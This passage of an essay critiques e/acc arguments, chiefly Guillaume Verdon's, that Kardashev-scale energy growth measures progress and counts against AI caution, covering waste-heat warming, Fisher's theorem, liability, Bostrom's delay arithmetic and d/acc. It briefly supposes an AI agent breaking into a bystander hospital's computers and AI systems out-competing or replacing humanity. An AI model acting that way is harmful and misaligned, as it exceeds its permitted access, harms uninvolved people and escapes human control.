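Engineers who build AI systems try to make them use less energy. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, rates hardware by "Agents per Megawatt", so a machine scores higher if it does the same work with less power. Verdon's own company, Extropic, promotes its chips by saying they could run AI with far less energy than today's processors.

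This is not hypocritical, because Verdon can expect cheaper computation to lead people to use much more of it, as Jevons would have predicted. For AI, he is probably right. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so people would quickly use any power they saved. But if Extropic's chips work, its customers will benefit immediately, whether or not energy use ever rises.

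### A thousand times more

Continued growth in energy use would eventually warm the planet through waste heat, even if nobody burned fossil fuels.

Andreessen's thousandfold increase, applied to 8.3 billion people each using the American average of 9,000 watts (lower than Morris's figure), would come to about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 147 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, so people would be adding more than 60 per cent to the planet's heat supply.

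A warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and the planet warms until the outflow matches the inflow. Balbi and Lingam's equation for this can be written as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/A)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is the heat people release per square metre, and A is the sunlight absorbed per square metre. With Q at 147 and A at 238, the warming is about 37 °C. The equation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably increase the warming. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

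Smaller increases in energy use would cause harm much sooner. Using 10¹⁶ watts, Sagan's threshold for Type I, would warm the planet by nearly 6 °C if all the power came from fission or fusion on Earth. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about that size collapses biodiversity worldwide, and other work in which large regions become uninhabitable for people at 12 °C of warming. Human energy use now releases only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with about 2.7 trapped by the greenhouse gases people have added.

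Solar power is different because most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth becomes heat with or without panels. But panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they also absorb some light that would have been reflected into space. Perfectly black panels over the whole planet would reach Verdon's version of Type I, but by the same equation they would warm the planet by about 27 °C.

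Energy that people collect and use in space doesn't have this problem, since the heat radiates away without reaching Earth. Beaming the power down would bring the heat with it, but orbital data centers avoid this because they only need to send down information. Nearly everyone lives on Earth, though, so most of the climb up the Kardashev scale would have to happen away from people, and whether they benefited would depend on what was sent back to Earth.

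Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilization whose energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth, which for humanity was around 1800. They say such a civilization could destroy itself, stop growing, or move its energy use off the planet. They also mention shading the planet to offset the heat. They estimate that a planet-bound civilization could reach a K of at most 0.85 to 0.9, but this looks like a slip, because their formula gives about 1.17 for a planet at the cold edge of the Sun's habitable zone, the range of distances at which water can stay liquid. Earth is near the warm edge and can take much less added heat.

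Expanding into space may not take much more energy. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, argue that the Kardashev scale is better understood as an upper limit on the starlight a civilization could collect, which no real civilization would quite reach because some energy is always wasted. They compare it with ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. Only one passes Type I, and two use less energy than we do today. In a scenario called "Golden Age", people have access to the solar system from Venus to Neptune on about a third more energy than humanity uses now. These scenarios are imagined, not predictions, but they show that a grand future need not come with a high Kardashev rating.

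### Other yardsticks

Sagan's letter grades for information would reflect some of the progress that a measure of energy use leaves out, including much of the progress in computing. But the grades are now badly out of date. In 1973 he gave humanity an H, which stood for about 10¹³ bits, an amount that would now fit on a laptop. Information is also at least as easy as energy to increase without making any real progress. A file of random digits contains more information, in the technical sense, than a novel of the same length, because the digits can't be compressed.

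The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin proposed ranking civilizations by how far they have spread, from one planet to a solar system to a galaxy. This fits e/acc's hopes for interstellar travel, and a civilization couldn't raise its rank by wasting energy. But the ranking doesn't measure how well people live in the places they settle.

Another measure would count only useful work, such as the turning of a motor or the light from a lamp, and leave out the energy lost as heat. An efficient motor would then score as well as a wasteful one that did the same job. But a fan running in an empty room would still count, because the measure would include the air it moved whether or not anyone wanted it moved.

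Verdon's choice between pleasure, money and energy also leaves out measures that are both objective and close to what people value. Deaths are about as easy to count as watts, and it is hard to fake a low infant mortality rate for long without keeping babies alive. Life expectancy is incomplete, since it counts a year in prison the same as a year at home, and it may stop rising long before life stops improving. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy with schooling and income, but its designers had to decide how much weight to give each one. Verdon hoped to avoid this kind of judgement by using energy, but giving all the weight to energy is also a judgement.

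## Does the energy measure count against caution about AI?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon uses the Kardashev scale to argue against slowing AI down. He describes two possible futures. In one, people build AI, augment themselves with it, spread to other planets and "climb up the Kardashev Scale". In the other, there is "a hard cutoff", and humanity gives up whatever AI would have made possible. He thinks we owe it to future people to pursue the first, because a larger civilization could support more of them.

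Verdon argues that delaying AI has an opportunity cost, because it also delays growth in energy use and the lives that growth would support. This holds only if AI is the main means of climbing the Kardashev scale. Andreessen makes a similar argument in his manifesto without relying on energy. He writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He is concerned with people alive now who might die of a disease or in a car crash, whereas most of the people in Verdon's argument are not yet born. How much harm a delay does depends heavily on which of these groups one counts.

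### Variance and Fisher's theorem

E/acc's founders also object to regulation because they think it suppresses variety. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue that competitive markets with a lot of "variance" are better than central control at finding useful things. Verdon repeated the point in July 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He said that "doomers", his word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, are killing variance to feel in control, and that this kills exploration too.

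The notes support this with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the founders' version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple model shows why. Suppose each type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population and grows at a constant rate fᵢ. Types that grow faster than the average rate, f̄, gain share:

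dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Multiplying both sides by fᵢ and adding up all the types gives

df̄/dt = Var(f)

If half of an industry grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6 per cent, the variance is 0.0004, and the average growth rate of 4 per cent rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. If every firm grew at 4 per cent, selection would have no effect and the average would not change. Fisher's own theorem is narrower, because it counts only a heritable part of the variance and only the change that selection causes, excluding the effects of changes in the environment.

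The arithmetic carries over to markets as long as fast-growing firms keep growing fast. But "fitness" here means growth, so a firm that grows by polluting its neighbours' water is as fit as one that grows by making better shoes. Unless new firms keep arriving with new ideas, the model also ends in monopoly, as the faster type takes over the whole industry and the variance falls to zero. A loss of variance is not always a loss of progress, since a regulator who closed the slower half of the industry would remove all the variance and immediately raise the average to 6 per cent.

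The bigger problem is that selection works only if some competitors survive. When a restaurant fails, its rivals learn from the mistake and diners go elsewhere. This is a good argument for letting people experiment with most technologies, including most uses of AI. It doesn't justify an experiment that might kill everyone, because if it did, no population would be left to improve.

### Forecasts, markets and liability

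Verdon doesn't think anyone can say how likely AI is to eventually kill all or most people. When Fridman asks for his estimate of that probability, known as p(doom), he declines to give one. He thinks evolution has biased us towards imagining frightening futures. He also thinks civilization is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow exponentially until a forecast is worthless. When he meets people who expect doom, he asks them to lay out the chain of events and give a probability for each step, and he says the chain very often includes a highly unlikely step.

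It is fair to ask for wide margins of error on estimates of p(doom), but chaos doesn't rule out every forecast. Meteorologists can predict that January will be colder than July, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. Verdon's argument also applies to good outcomes. If the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the danger, it is also too chaotic for him to know that AI will carry us up the Kardashev scale. He also compares the likelihood of different futures himself when he says that tyranny is much more likely than the scenarios he associates with science fiction.

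Verdon would rather rely on markets and liability than on what he calls heavy-handed regulation. He says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and independent auditors will emerge to certify reliable ones. When Fridman asks whether there is any argument for caution, Verdon replies that "the market will exhibit caution" because, he says, nobody invests in things that harm them.

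This should work well for faults that customers notice and that cost them money. Clients will soon leave an AI accountant that keeps losing invoices. It works less well when the harm falls on other people or is too large for the company to pay for, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Suppose an AI agent working for one company broke into the computers of a hospital that had never bought or used it. As a bystander, the hospital could not have protected itself by choosing a different product. It might sue afterwards, but only if it could work out whose agent was responsible, and a payment would not undo any harm to its patients.

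Independent checks have begun to appear, roughly as Verdon predicted. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has started working with evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but Amodei wants the law to require it of every leading AI company, so he doesn't seem to expect the market alone to bring it about.

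Competition can also punish caution. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies state that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. In Part 2 he describes pressure in the other direction. When people turn down a job elsewhere because they prefer one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the other company, which then usually takes more interest in the practice. This gives some support to Verdon's idea that markets reward caution, though Amodei is not a neutral source.

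### Concentrated power

Verdon fears that large companies and governments will use AI safety rules to keep AI for themselves, which is one of his worries about regulation that doesn't depend on energy. He calls the resulting authoritarian control "the darkest timeline". There is plenty of historical support for his fear, since people with unchecked power have often done terrible things with it. On Manifold, he says the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. To prevent this, he wants to spread AI as widely as possible, especially through open-source software.

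This is probably his strongest argument against some kinds of regulation, and people can accept it without caring about the Kardashev scale. The scale could even lead them away from it, because a dictatorship that covered the deserts with solar panels would rank higher than a free society that used less energy.

### Six weeks in a billion years

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) started from an opportunity cost much like Verdon's but recommended caution. He described stars heating empty rooms and black holes swallowing unused energy that an advanced civilization could have used to support worthwhile lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could simulate human minds,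 the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

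The reasoning works for energy as well as for lives. Suppose civilization could last T years and capture energy at a steady rate throughout. A delay of d years costs d/T of the total, while lowering the probability of extinction by x adds about x of the total to what we can expect. The delay is therefore worth it if

x > d/T

With T at a billion years, a delay of 10 million years must reduce the risk by 1 percentage point to break even, which matches Bostrom's figure. A six-week delay (0.115 years) must reduce it by only about one part in nine billion.

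Anthropic has just tried a delay of about this length. Amodei argues in Part 2 of his essay that AI companies need to slow down enough to handle the risks, though he rejects a full pause. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

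The delay to AI as a whole is much shorter, because Anthropic's research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days using a model. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The opportunity cost is then less than one part in a hundred billion. A delay this short may also do little to reduce the danger, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. But even a ten-year delay would raise the opportunity cost to only one part in a hundred million.

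A supporter of e/acc might object that growth compounds, so losing six weeks now means less energy at every later date. If energy use grew at 2 per cent a year right up to the end, a six-week delay would reduce the total by about 0.2 per cent. But at that rate, energy use would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years and the galaxy's in about 2,800. Even if civilization could keep up that pace for so long, growth would have to slow soon afterwards, and Bostrom's reasoning would hold for almost all of the billion years.

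Verdon told Hsu that he is trying to maximize the "coherence time of civilization", or how long it lasts. Anyone with that goal has even more reason to put survival ahead of speed.

Andreessen's version of the opportunity cost holds up better. Bostrom accepts that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, because many of them will die before better technology arrives. About 62 million people die each year. If AI ended all death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, postponing it by two and a half days would lead to about 425,000 more deaths, or one person in 20,000. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.005 percentage points. A ten-year slowdown would lead to about 620 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by around 7.5 percentage points.

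That is a serious case against a long slowdown, at least for people who think the risk is small or the cures are close. But it depends on counting deaths, the kind of measure Verdon hoped energy would replace.

### When a delay doesn't end

Verdon's main reply is that slowing down could turn into stopping. He talks about "killing AI in the womb" and mentions Germany, where environmental campaigns helped close the nuclear power stations and left the country more dependent on Russia. A temporary rule can outlast the reason for it, and a government that gained control of AI in an emergency might refuse to give it back.

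Bostrom's framework can take this into account. He counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential risk, even if nobody dies, and a lasting ban or a world dictatorship could qualify. By the same arithmetic that makes the loss from a short delay look small, any chance of a permanent delay is a very large expected loss. If a six-week delay cut the risk of extinction by one in a million but had a two in a million chance of leading to permanent stagnation, it would be expected to do more harm than good.

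The answer therefore depends on how a particular kind of caution changes each of these probabilities. A company that postpones one training run until January seems unlikely to bring about a dictatorship, but a world authority with the power to shut down any data center might be more likely to. The Kardashev scale doesn't help in choosing between these two kinds of caution, and because Verdon refuses to estimate such probabilities, it is difficult for him to say that the risks of caution are larger.

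### Who would do the climbing?

If AI replaced humanity and then harnessed all the Sun's energy, it would score 2.06 under Sagan's formula, higher than anything people have achieved. By the Kardashev scale, this would count as great progress even though humanity had disappeared.

E/acc's founders don't entirely reject this outcome. In the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't care whether minds run on brains or machines. They expect consciousness will have to move to machines to reach the stars. They also tell readers not to worry about highly intelligent "zombies" that feel nothing, because they say conscious minds will have a thermodynamic advantage. They give no evidence for this advantage, and a data center can draw a gigawatt whether or not anything inside it is conscious.

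Verdon sounded more reassuring when he spoke to Fridman. He said that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI that has no biological roots. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development resembles evolution but thinks natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon answered that people run the AIs they find useful, which puts pressure on AIs to serve us. He compared this to how people domesticated wolves into dogs.

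The comparison works only while people control the breeding. Humans turned wolves into dogs by controlling which animals had food and which had puppies. If AI systems come to run companies and choose which other systems to use, they may select for whatever is useful to themselves. Fridman made a related point, that humans are creating the selection pressure "right now" but can't anticipate all the consequences.

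Verdon also thinks humans and AI will be a powerful combination, and he doubts that AI alone would necessarily displace it. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for some years, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Other kinds of work may turn out differently. But Verdon told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement produces the most growth, and by that principle, people will lose out if they ever slow growth down.

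By 2026 Verdon had moved partway back towards the notes. He told Hsu that he expects every path to happen, including machines "completely unanchored from humans", and is at peace with this. He hopes for a symbiosis and wants to avoid unnecessary suffering on the way there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained about this kind of shift in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary on Verdon's debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy. He wished that Verdon would "fully own or disown each of his positions" and not get so carried away with physics metaphors.

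Conscious machines could plausibly have lives worth caring about. That is a reason to find out whether machines are conscious and whether their lives go well, but it doesn't make the loss of humanity acceptable. Measuring how much power they use wouldn't settle any of this.

### Choosing what to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of e/acc's optimism. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto, he says that technology will make the future far brighter than the present, and he rejects keeping the world roughly as it is. But he thinks "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He describes accelerationists as seeing danger behind us and utopia ahead. He agrees that danger lies behind us but sees several paths forward, some of them bad.

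Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Better air filters, for example, make a building safer from any airborne germ, whether it came from nature or a laboratory. Buterin doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce enough of these technologies, since people who never catch a disease seldom know whom to pay for protecting them.

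Verdon and Buterin debated each other on the a16z crypto show in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which Andreessen's venture capital firm reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. Both men worry about concentrated power. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that Verdon thinks accelerating technology broadly is the best antidote to monopoly, while Buterin wants people to build decentralized defences deliberately. Broad acceleration could well weaken a monopoly on ordinary software, but it is a riskier answer to engineered viruses, because one attacker can do enormous harm even if everyone else has the same tools.

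Verdon has come close to conceding that progress depends on choosing a direction as well as on speed. He told Hsu that people who become obsessed with bioweapons start exploring designs near the worst outcomes, and then a virus may leak from a lab. He meant it as a warning about dwelling on doom, but if he is right, some research is better left undone.

Buterin doesn't want to wait indefinitely either. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he said in the debate that reaching artificial general intelligence in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year one unacceptable. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even 400 years would use up less than a millionth of a billion-year future, so Buterin presumably cares a lot about the people who would live and die in the meantime. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year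 path.
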